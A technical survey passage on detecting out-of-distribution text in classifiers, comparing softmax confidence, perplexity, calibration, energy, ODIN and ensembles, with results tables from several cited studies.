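*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) leaves out text meant for a different task, such as image captions or translation exercises sent to a sentiment classifier, because users typically know what a system is for and rarely send such text. The paper examines the two kinds of shift separately, and its analysis explains why softmax confidence responds so differently to them.

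They assume that the features of a text x are either semantic features, φ_s(x), which depend on the label, or background features, φ_b(x), which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature because it is more common in positive reviews, while "movie" is a background feature because it is equally common in positive and negative ones. A book review might keep "beautifully" but replace "movie" with "book". Formally, they assume that the two groups are independent and that the background features have the same distribution under every label y, that is, p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)).

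The probability of a label given the text is then

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p(φ_b(x) | y) p(φ_s(x) | y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) p(y).

The first step is Bayes' rule without the denominator p(x), which is the same for every label. The second step splits the probability of the text into a background factor and a semantic factor, which requires background and semantics to be independent within each label. The background factor is also the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

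For example, if "soup" is equally rare in positive and negative reviews, replacing "movie" with "soup" makes a review much rarer but leaves an ideal classifier's confidence unchanged.

Real features don't divide neatly into semantic and background ones. "Cold" is a complaint about soup but not about beer, so a change of topic can change what the semantic features mean. A trained classifier also only approximates the true probabilities, and its confidence may depend on background words that happened to appear with one label in the training data.

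#### A simulation with known probabilities

Arora and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data, where they could calculate the true probabilities. Each input has 200 numerical features and one of two equally common labels. The semantic features average 1 under one label and −1 under the other, while the background features average 0 under both. All the features vary independently with a variance of 1. The log-odds of the first label, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the second, are then exactly twice the sum of the semantic features, and the background features have no effect on them.

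The semantic shift experiment used 40 semantic features and varied how many of them the familiar and unfamiliar inputs shared. The log-odds for familiar inputs average 80 or −80, depending on the label. If the unfamiliar inputs share none of the 40 features, their log-odds average 0, so confidence is much lower. Softmax confidence generally beat a detector based on the true density p(x), although both were nearly perfect when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs shared no semantic features.

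In the background shift, both groups of inputs move the same distance along the background features. This doesn't change the log-odds, so confidence cannot detect the shift at any distance. The density-based detector did better as the shift grew.

### Softmax confidence compared with perplexity

With real text nobody knows p(x), so Arora and colleagues estimated it with a language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. They used perplexity as the OOD score. For a text of T tokens, it is

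perplexity(x) = exp[−(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})].

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Text that the model predicts poorly has a higher perplexity and counts as more unfamiliar.

Averaging over tokens stops the score from depending directly on length. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* that SST-2 excerpts average 19 tokens and full-length IMDB film reviews average 230. If every token had a probability of 0.1, texts of those lengths would have total probabilities of 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²³⁰, but both would have a perplexity of 10. When Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB and used the total probability as the score, nearly every SST-2 excerpt scored as more familiar than the IMDB reviews, so the AUROC was close to zero.

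They compared the two scores on 14 pairs of datasets. The softmax confidence came from RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify the familiar texts. The perplexity came from GPT-2, a language model of similar size fine-tuned on the same texts without labels. In the first two pairs below, which are semantic shifts, the classifier trained on five classes of HuffPost news or four classes of Wikipedia articles (DBPedia), and the unfamiliar texts came from the remaining classes. The other twelve are mainly background shifts between sentiment datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp business reviews) or between datasets that test whether one sentence implies another (SNLI, RTE and MNLI).

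| Familiar → unfamiliar | AUROC, softmax confidence (%) | AUROC, perplexity (%) | Accuracy, familiar → unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes → 36 others | 78.9 | 60.2 | no correct label |
| DBPedia, 4 classes → 10 others | 88.8 | 75.4 | no correct label |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 66.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 → 92.0 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 | 93.8 → 94.4 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 82.6 | 96.9 | 95.5 → 89.2 |
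| IMDB → Yelp | 67.1 | 77.9 | 95.5 → 95.4 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 85.9 | 98.9 | 98.2 → 88.9 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 61.8 | 86.6 | 98.2 → 93.2 |
| SNLI → RTE | 78.7 | 94.6 | 90.1 → 67.5 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 75.6 | 96.7 | 90.1 → 77.9 |
| RTE → SNLI | 45.1 | 81.2 | 75.1 → 82.0 |
| RTE → MNLI | 55.5 | 81.4 | 75.1 → 77.3 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 56.1 | 75.7 | 84.8 → 80.4 |
| MNLI → RTE | 76.5 | 68.0 | 84.8 → 76.5 |

The results largely match the simulation. Softmax confidence did better on both semantic shifts, scoring 78.9% on unseen news classes where perplexity scored 60.2%. Perplexity did better on every background shift except MNLI and RTE, eleven of the twelve. The gap was widest for SST-2 and Yelp, where perplexity scored 98.7% and softmax confidence 57.5%. MNLI may be an exception because it covers ten genres, so a language model trained on it may assign higher probability to text from a new source.

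Which score does better can also depend on the measure. On DBPedia, softmax confidence had an AUROC 13 points higher than perplexity did, but perplexity produced fewer false alarms when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts. It still flagged 78.3% of the familiar texts, so neither score would have been usable at that threshold.

Arora and colleagues also varied the size of the shift in real text. They appended Wikipedia text to familiar SST-2 excerpts and online comments to unfamiliar ones, adding between 25 and 200 words. Longer additions made detection by perplexity easier and had less effect on softmax confidence. They then started with 40 news classes as familiar and moved ten at a time to the unfamiliar set. In this test, softmax confidence was more sensitive than perplexity, and it detected unfamiliar text better as more classes moved.

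Softmax confidence became much better at telling Yelp reviews from IMDB ones when the classifier was a version of RoBERTa about three times as large, while its performance on news classes hardly changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents some background features, but they tested only these two pairs.

#### Does the contrast hold on other datasets?

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight pairs, averaging over five training runs, and found the same contrast. On their four semantic shifts, the average AUROC was 77.8% for softmax confidence and 61.0% for perplexity. On their four background shifts, it was 65.5% for softmax confidence and 74.3% for perplexity.

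The results behind those averages vary widely. For semantic shifts, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 19.1% on CLINC, the intent dataset that Larson and colleagues built, and 51.2% on another intent dataset, but 72.2% and 85.1% on two sets of news topics. Softmax confidence may therefore be useful for detecting unfamiliar text in an assistant with clearly separate intents, but of little use in a news classifier.

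Perplexity also failed clearly on some background shifts. Two of the pairs involved detecting toxic language in tweets and in Wikipedia comments. With a language model trained on tweets, using perplexity classified 94.5% of the Wikipedia comments as familiar. With one trained on Wikipedia comments, it classified 96.8% of the tweets as familiar. Both figures are about what guessing would give. Softmax confidence was only slightly better, at 89.8% and 96.3%.

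The size of perplexity's advantage may depend on the experimental setup. For SST-2 and IMDB, Chen and colleagues found that perplexity had an FPR95 of 64.7%, which means its AUROC could not have been above 96.8%. But Arora and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.9% with the same kind of language model.

These results all concern the perplexity of the input. Perplexity can also be computed on the summary or translation a model writes, which is closer to softmax confidence because it measures how sure the model is of its answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that output perplexities for familiar and unfamiliar documents overlap heavily. A model trained to summarise one news dataset, XSum, even had lower output perplexity on another, CNN/Daily Mail, than on XSum itself.

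### When high confidence is justified

The SST-2 classifier's confidence barely distinguished Yelp reviews from film reviews, with an AUROC of 57.5%. But the classifier was 94.4% accurate on the Yelp reviews, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews, so its high confidence was mostly justified. Someone who only wants correct sentiment labels might not mind that the confidence scores were poor at detecting the change of source.

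Across the twelve background shifts in the table, softmax confidence detected unfamiliar text better when the classifier made more mistakes on it. In the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, the AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9%. In the other seven it was 67.1% or lower. The most extreme pair was RTE and SNLI, where accuracy rose by 6.9 points on the unfamiliar text and the AUROC was 45.1%, so the classifier tended to be a little more confident on that text than on its own test set.

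Softmax confidence was also close to chance at detecting a change of genre within MNLI. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five genres (fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides) and tested it on the other four. The AUROC of softmax confidence was between 45% and 59% on all 20 pairs, and accuracy on the new genres was never below 80%. The lowest AUROC, 45.3%, came from the classifier trained on *Slate* and tested on government documents. That classifier was more accurate on government documents (87.8%) than on *Slate* (82.5%).

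This also helps interpret the result from Li and colleagues, whose MNLI classifier accepted nearly all SNLI pairs as familiar. The classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on MNLI was 80.4% accurate on SNLI, only 4.4 points below its accuracy on familiar pairs. If Li and colleagues' model was about as accurate, most of its answers on the SNLI pairs it accepted were correct.

Whether a detector should flag a background shift depends on what will be done with the flagged text. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier to the new source may be more useful than detecting the shift, since classifiers often perform well despite such shifts. Chen and colleagues prefer to reject the text where mistakes have serious consequences, and note that accuracy often drops substantially. In the table, accuracy fell by 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE but rose slightly from SST-2 to Yelp, which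 supports both positions. Without labelled examples from the new source, it is hard to know in advance whether accuracy will drop.

That defence does not work for semantic shifts, because every label the model can give is wrong. On the news classes, when one familiar and one unfamiliar article were paired at random, softmax confidence was higher for the unfamiliar article in about one in five pairs.

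### Surface differences between datasets

Good detection results can also be misleading, because two datasets may differ in ways that make them trivial to tell apart. Arora and colleagues checked this by training a logistic regression classifier on word counts from both the familiar and unfamiliar texts, using 80% of the test data for training and the rest for evaluation. The classifier ignores word order and has no pretrained knowledge of language, but it achieved an AUROC of at least 96.7% on all twelve background shifts and 100% on four of them.

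An IMDB review is on average twelve times as long as an SST-2 excerpt, so a rule that flags anything over 100 tokens would probably separate the two datasets well. The same rule would not help a company whose customers start writing about a new product in messages of the usual length. A high AUROC on SST-2 and IMDB is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise subtler changes.

Unlike ordinary detectors, the word-count classifier has the advantage of learning from examples of the unfamiliar text, so its success shows only that the texts contain obvious clues. Softmax confidence reflected little of those clues on SST-2 and Yelp, where it scored 57.5%, compared with 99.8% for the word-count classifier. This fits the earlier analysis, since words that reveal a review's source may be unrelated to its sentiment.

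For the two semantic shifts, word counts separated the DBPedia classes with an AUROC of 99.6% but the news classes with only 72.0%, below the 78.9% that softmax confidence achieved without seeing any unfamiliar articles. Arora and colleagues intended the word-count classifier as an estimate of the best possible performance, but the news result shows that other methods can exceed it. The classifier is more useful as a check on how easy a pair of datasets is to tell apart.

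### Challenge datasets

Researchers build challenge datasets to expose mistakes that ordinary test sets miss. Arora and colleagues tested both scores on eight of these datasets and found neither reliable.

| Familiar data | Challenge examples | AUROC, softmax confidence (%) | AUROC, perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| MNLI | HANS: high word overlap without implication | 55.0 | 98.3 |
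| MNLI | Irrelevant negation added | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| MNLI | "and true is true" added once | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| MNLI | "and true is true" added five times | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| MNLI | Spelling errors | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| MNLI | A word replaced to create an antonym | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| MNLI | Numerical reasoning | 75.8 | 27.5 |

Softmax confidence works poorly as a detector when a feature that predicted the label in training no longer does. In MNLI, a second sentence that repeats most of the words in the first is often implied by it, so a classifier can learn to rely on the overlap. HANS consists of template sentences in which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. A similar example is "The judge thanked the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer thanked the judge". The overlap is as high as in training, so it gives no signal that would lower the classifier's confidence. These failures are more serious than the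 one on Yelp because the high confidence comes from a feature that no longer predicts the label.

Perplexity detected HANS almost perfectly, probably because its templates look unlike ordinary MNLI text. It failed on the examples with repetition because language models give repeated phrases a high probability, so adding "and true is true" five times made a text seem more familiar. The antonym examples repeat a whole sentence with one word changed, and perplexity almost always ranked them as more familiar than real MNLI pairs, with an AUROC of 4.5%. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on perplexity.

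A spelling mistake or an added "and true is true" does not change whether one sentence implies another, so a confident answer on these examples may still be correct. This explanation fits the edited film reviews less well, because the editors reversed the sentiment while changing as little as possible. Even the word-count classifier reached only 77.5% on them.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar text

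If confidence falls when a classifier makes more mistakes, it may still be useful for deciding which answers to trust. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested how closely confidence matches accuracy in BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence implies another (trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI), recognising paraphrases (trained on Quora questions, tested on tweets), and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options (trained on SWAG, tested on the harder HellaSWAG).

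Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts the n predictions into ten bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy:

error = Σ_k (b_k / n) |acc(k) − conf(k)|,

where b_k is the number of predictions in bin k. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and 40 fall in a bin with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

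| Model | Familiar → unfamiliar | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 90.0 → 73.5 | 2.5 → 7.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 91.2 → 78.8 | 1.9 → 3.6 |
| BERT | Quora → Twitter | 90.3 → 87.6 | 2.7 → 8.5 |
| RoBERTa | Quora → Twitter | 91.1 → 86.7 | 2.3 → 9.6 |
| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 79.4 → 34.5 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 82.5 → 41.7 | 1.8 → 11.9 |

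Calibration was good on familiar text and worse on unfamiliar text in every case, but the calibration errors were small compared with the largest drops in accuracy. A model's average confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than the calibration error, so BERT's average confidence was at least 76.9% on SWAG and at most 47.1% on HellaSWAG. This is a large drop, though BERT's confidence on HellaSWAG was probably still higher than its accuracy.

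#### Corrections and model size

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant chosen on familiar data. It reduced BERT's calibration error from 2.5 to 0.9 points on SWAG but left it at about 12.8 on HellaSWAG. The best constant for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, and the second value cannot be determined from SWAG alone.

Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct label slightly less than all the probability, had the opposite effect. For RoBERTa, it cut the error on HellaSWAG from 11.9 points to 2.1 but raised it on SWAG from 1.8 to 8.8. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) similarly found that smoothing made calibration worse on every familiar dataset and better on the unfamiliar ones, except for RoBERTa on MNLI.

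Good calibration on familiar text does not reliably predict good calibration elsewhere. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared BERT Base (110 million parameters) with smaller versions that have as few as 4 million. After training on SNLI, the smallest model had a calibration error of 2.6 points on that dataset, and BERT Base had an error of 2.7. On MNLI, which they had not been trained on, their errors were 19.6 and 7.3 points. The difference between the two models was much smaller when they identified paraphrases in tweets, where their errors were 8.9 and 7.6 points.

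#### Why calibration cannot replace detection

Desai and Durrett see calibration as a more general approach than OOD detection because it does not require a sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar text, which helps when the source of the text changes gradually. But their approach relies on at least one of the known labels being correct. On news articles from an unseen class, accuracy is zero, so a calibrated classifier would need a confidence of zero, but softmax confidence can't go below 20% with five labels.

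A calibrated model's confidence also doesn't necessarily distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to tag the names of people, organisations and places in company filings to the US financial regulator, then tested it on financial news and general tweets. They measured how well confidence detected tagging errors, not unfamiliar texts.

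| Test text | Share of extracted names that were correct (%) | AUROC for detecting errors (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 66.7 | 92.2 | 10.2 |
| Financial news | 39.1 | 63.3 | 7.1 |
| Tweets | 35.2 | 61.5 | 7.4 |

Calibration error was slightly lower on unfamiliar text, but confidence became a poor guide to which names were wrong. Each test set had only about 300 sentences, so the small differences in calibration may be noise. AUROC, however, fell by about 30 points, much more than it varied between training runs. In the same tests, small generative models made more errors on the filings, but their best confidence scores lost less reliability on the unfamiliar text.

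Calibration can also fail almost completely when a model classifies whole texts. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human writing from AI writing, each time leaving out one of ten subject domains and testing on it. Accuracy fell well below its usual level in all ten tests, yet the classifier's confidence was at least 95% on 99.4% of the 10,000 unfamiliar texts. A human reviewer who checked only the texts below 95% confidence would have seen about 60 of them.

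## Computing a different score from the same outputs

Softmax confidence is one of many scores you can compute from a classifier's logits. Switching to another takes a few lines of code and no retraining, so it is usually the first fix people try. The table below applies six scores to two sets of logits that differ only by a constant. In the formulas, p_k is the softmax probability of label k, z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the mean of the logits. A higher score always means less familiar text.

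| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (12, 11, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | −max p_k | −0.665 | −0.665 |
| Softmax confidence at temperature 2 | −max softmax(z/2) | −0.506 | −0.506 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k ln p_k | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Rescaled largest logit | −(z_max − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖ | −0.707 | −0.707 |
| Largest logit | −z_max | −2 | −12 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_k) | −2.41 | −12.41 |

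Only the largest logit and the energy distinguish the two inputs, because they depend on the overall level of the logits.

### Temperature scaling

With temperature scaling, the calibration correction described earlier, the probability of label k at temperature T is

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, which approaches 1/K for K classes as T grows. Guo and colleagues choose T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on labelled validation examples, with the network's weights fixed. Because T is the only number to find, this takes about ten steps of a standard optimiser, or a fraction of a second. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

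The text experiments used networks that predate BERT. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 8.0 to 4.1 points on newsgroup posts and from 6.6 to 1.8 on positive and negative film reviews. It did not help on Reuters news, where the error was already below one point. Newer models may need less correction. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated.

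These are improvements in calibration on familiar data. Because T is the same for every input, it can affect detection only by changing how confidence ranks inputs.

### With two labels, the ranking cannot change

For a classifier with two labels, temperature scaling and entropy always rank inputs exactly as softmax confidence does. To prove this, let d be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit. The confidence is then

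c = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)],

and at temperature T it is 1 / [1 + exp(−d/T)]. Both rise whenever d rises, so both put inputs in order of d. The entropy is −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), and its derivative with respect to c is ln[(1 − c)/c]. The derivative is negative for every c above 0.5, and with two labels c is never below 0.5. Entropy therefore falls whenever confidence rises.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, so all three scores give the same results, apart from ties caused by rounding. Arora and colleagues would have separated film reviews from Yelp reviews just as poorly at any temperature or with entropy. Anyone running a two-label sentiment or toxicity classifier can skip these fixes.

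### Three or more labels

With three or more labels, softmax confidence and entropy can rank requests differently. Suppose one request has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. Softmax confidence ranks the first as slightly more unfamiliar because its highest probability is lower. Entropy ranks the second as much more unfamiliar, at 1.03 compared with 0.69, because its probability is spread over all three labels.

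High temperatures can have a similar effect. The logits (1.5, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.691 and the logits (0.5, 0, −10) give 0.622. At a temperature of 10, the confidences are 0.367 and 0.435, so the order reverses. The reason is that exp(−m/T) is close to 1 − m/T when T is large. If m_j is the lead of the top logit over that of label j, then

confidence = 1 / [1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j/T)] ≈ 1 / [K − (1/T) Σ_j m_j],

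where the sums run over all labels except the top one. At high temperatures, then, confidence ranks inputs by the top logit's average lead over all the others, while at ordinary temperatures the closest rival matters most. This could help a detector tell ambiguous requests from unfamiliar ones. A customer who might mean either *balance* or *transfer* but certainly has not lost a card produces one close rival and one distant one, and that request is perfectly familiar.

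#### ODIN

ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, is the best-known detector that uses a high temperature. They tried temperatures up to 1,000, far higher than calibration requires, and found that the benefit levelled off above about 100. In their image classifiers, a picture of a dog gave a high logit for *dog*, a fairly high one for *cat* and low ones for vehicles. On an unfamiliar picture, the logits other than the highest tended to be closer together. The fairly high *cat* logit lowers ordinary softmax confidence in the dog picture, and a high temperature reduces this effect.

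ODIN also changes the input x slightly before scoring it. If c_T(x) is the confidence at temperature T, the new input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln c_T(x)).

The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the confidence, and ε is the size of the change. The same small change tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The method requires a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass to score the changed image.

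For one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on patches cropped from photographs of other objects. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained the same type of network on 80 of the 100 classes in a related dataset and tested it on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. A text assistant faces the same kind of problem when a request falls outside its intents but resembles one of them.

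Liang and colleagues also tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, which few practitioners could do, although they report that the choice of images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the method so that ε can be chosen without unfamiliar images. Liang and colleagues left language to future work. Words are discrete, so any perturbation of text has to apply to the word vectors.

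### Largest logit and energy

The largest logit and the energy score can separate inputs that have identical probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed energy for this purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Its relation to softmax confidence is simple:

energy = ln(confidence) − z_max.

For the logits (2, 1, 0), the energy is −0.41 − 2 = −2.41. When confidence is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so energy is almost the same as the negative of the largest logit. The two never differ by more than ln K, which is about 5 for a classifier with 150 intents.

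The equation implies that if two inputs have the same largest logit, energy ranks the one with the *higher* confidence as more unfamiliar. For example, the logits (5, 0, 0) have a higher energy (−5.01) than (5, 5, 0) (−5.70). This ranking makes sense if large logits are evidence that a text fits a known label, since the second text fits two labels. Liu and colleagues argue that softmax confidence loses information by combining the energy with the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so the two partly cancel when added.

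On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, energy reduced the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six. Energy needs no tuning and takes no more computation than softmax confidence, but it needs the original logits, and many programs return only probabilities or their logarithms. The exponentials of log-probabilities always add up to 1, so an energy computed from them is zero for every input.

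#### Training does not set the overall level

Energy need not track the probability density of the inputs, although Liu and colleagues describe the two as theoretically aligned. They would be aligned if exp(−energy) were proportional to p(x), but cross-entropy training does not enforce that. Adding a constant to all the logits of a text leaves the loss unchanged, as explained in the section on training, but can shift the energy by any amount. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every text but rank the texts in opposite orders by energy.

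The gradient shows this too. For one training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct label and p_k otherwise. If *balance* is correct for the logits (2, 1, 0), the derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, which add up to zero. The loss therefore pushes the correct logit up by as much as it pushes the others down in total, and does not directly push the average logit up or down.

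Energy can still work because these pushes spread the logits apart and raise the largest one, which, as Liu and colleagues correctly argue, lowers the energy of familiar inputs. But the overall level of the logits is a by-product of how the network represents a text. If the average logit were the same for every input, the largest logit would rank inputs by its average lead over the others, exactly as softmax confidence does at a very high temperature.

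With two labels, even less remains. If m is the average of the two logits and d their difference, then

energy = −m − ln[exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)].

If m is constant, energy also ranks inputs by d, so it gives the same result as softmax confidence. It can do better or worse only when m varies. Some two-label classifiers output only the difference, as a single number, so they have no m.

### Rescaling the logits after training

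Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, take the opposite approach and remove both the level and the size of the logits. They subtract the mean, divide by the p-norm, and use the largest result as the confidence:

z′ = (z − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p, where ‖v‖_p = (Σ_k |v_k|^p)^(1/p).

The table at the start of this section used p = 2. In practice, p is chosen on labelled validation data, and fewer than 500 images were enough for classifiers with 1,000 classes. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the logits, so the method also works with log-probabilities.

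They aimed to detect wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. Of 84 image classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. The classifier with the worst confidence scores improved from 0.44 to 0.17 on a measure where 0 is a perfect ranking of errors and 1 is a random one. The improvements carried over to a newly collected test set and to corrupted images. The classifiers that benefited were often underconfident, which suggests that overconfidence, the usual complaint about softmax, is not always the problem.

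Dividing the logits by their norm may make unfamiliar text harder to detect, because it removes information about their size. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce smaller representations, and therefore smaller logits. With two labels, every input gets the same score, so the AUROC is 50%. The centred logits are d/2 and −d/2, and dividing by the norm turns the larger one into 2^(−1/p) whatever d is. Wei and colleagues normalise logits during training instead, which changes the classifier itself.

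### Energy and other scores on text

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran et al. (2023) compared eight scores that need no retraining or out-of-distribution examples, using fine-tuned RoBERTa. They trained each classifier five times and used the settings recommended in the scores' original papers.

One classifier was trained on seven classes of HuffPost headlines. Others were trained on the subtopics of one newsgroup category (computers, politics or sports) and tested on the other categories as unfamiliar text. Each sentiment classifier was trained on SST-2, IMDB or Yelp and tested on the other two as unfamiliar text. In the table, GradNorm scores an input by the size of the gradient in the final layer. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a text's representation to those of the training texts.

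| Familiar → unfamiliar | Softmax AUROC (%) | Energy AUROC (%) | GradNorm AUROC (%) | Nearest neighbours AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines → other headline classes | 74.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| Headlines → tweets | 74.8 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| Headlines → SST-2 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 96.4 |
| Headlines → Yelp | 95.3 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Headlines → other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.6 |
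| Headlines → shuffled words from familiar classes | 59.0 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Newsgroups, average of six pairs | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| Sentiment, average of six pairs | 81.9 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 92.3 |

Energy beat softmax confidence in every test with headlines or newsgroups. The improvement was largest on tweets, where FPR95 fell from 77.3% to 55.7%. On headlines from other classes, which are probably the most realistic test for a news classifier, FPR95 fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%, so a threshold based on energy would still accept about three in four of those headlines.

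On sentiment, energy was slightly worse than softmax confidence for all six pairs, by at most 1.1 points. Baran and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of shift and conclude that energy improves on softmax only for semantic shift. But their background-shift tests all used two labels and their other classifiers had at least four, so the number of labels could explain the contrast equally well. With two labels, the equation implies that the two scores should perform almost equally whenever the average logit carries little information. Energy also gained ten points on the tweets, which resemble the headline classes in topic but differ sharply in writing style, and this offers some support for the label explanation. A clearer test would be to run a classifier with several labels on text from a new source that has the same labels.

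More elaborate scores did not add much. ReAct, which caps unusually high values inside the network, stayed within 0.7 points of energy. KL-Matching, which compares an input's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, was worse than softmax confidence in every test, and so was DICE, which ignores part of the network's weights. Nearest neighbours did best in most tests, but ViM, which combines the representation with the logits, did better on newsgroups, averaging 98.1%.

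The experimental setup can affect results more than the choice of score. Softmax confidence separated SST-2 from Yelp with an AUROC of 75.7% in this benchmark, but only 57.5% in tests by Arora and colleagues, who used the same type of model. That 18-point difference is larger than any improvement from energy in the benchmark. Energy is also not guaranteed to help when there are several labels. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) found that it gave almost no average gain on RoBERTa-large.

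### Averaging several predictions

All the scores so far, except those that use gradients or representations, use only the information in one set of logits. Running several versions of the classifier on the same text adds information, because their predictions may differ.

Dropout is the least computationally demanding way to get several versions of a network. This training technique sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step, and programs normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, classifies the same text n times and averages the probabilities. An ensemble instead averages the probabilities from n networks that started training from different random weights. Both methods need about n times as much computation for each prediction, and an ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training.

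The score can be the confidence of the averaged probabilities p̄, or a measure of how much the runs disagree:

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ_i H(p⁽ⁱ⁾),

where H is entropy and p⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the probabilities from run i. Suppose a two-label classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in the next. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and the disagreement is 0.37. If both runs give 0.5 and 0.5, the averages are the same but the disagreement is zero. The proof that two-label scores are equivalent does not apply here, so averaging could improve a sentiment or toxicity classifier where entropy cannot.

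#### Dropout on clean and noisy text

In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) used five datasets of news, reviews and Wikipedia sentences to test whether dropout is worth the extra computation. They applied it only near the end of the network, so the 50 runs could share most of the computation. Even so, dropout took at least ten times as long as softmax. On the newsgroup test set, the runs took 1.09 seconds, compared with 0.013 seconds for a single pass.

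Removing the least certain 20% of the newsgroup posts raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about 86% to 94.5% with softmax confidence and to 92.3% with averaged dropout. Using the entropy of the labels chosen across the dropout runs gave 93.9%. Calibration errors with and without dropout differed by less than one point on every dataset.

Dropout did help when they added random noise to the BERT representations of the newsgroup posts. Softmax became highly overconfident, while the confidence of the averaged predictions stayed closer to their actual accuracy. This result is the most relevant to unfamiliar text, but noise in a representation is a crude substitute for a new topic or intent, and they did not measure OOD detection. Applying dropout throughout the network might give better estimates, but it would take much more computation.

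#### Ensembles and the amount of training data

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) measured detection on CLINC, the intent dataset from Larson and colleagues, in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. A single LSTM separated out-of-scope requests from familiar ones with an AUROC of 88%, and an ensemble of LSTMs reached 92%. BERT with dropout reached only 80%, but its training had gone badly, with 45% accuracy on familiar requests compared with 79% for the single LSTM, so the result is weak evidence about dropout.

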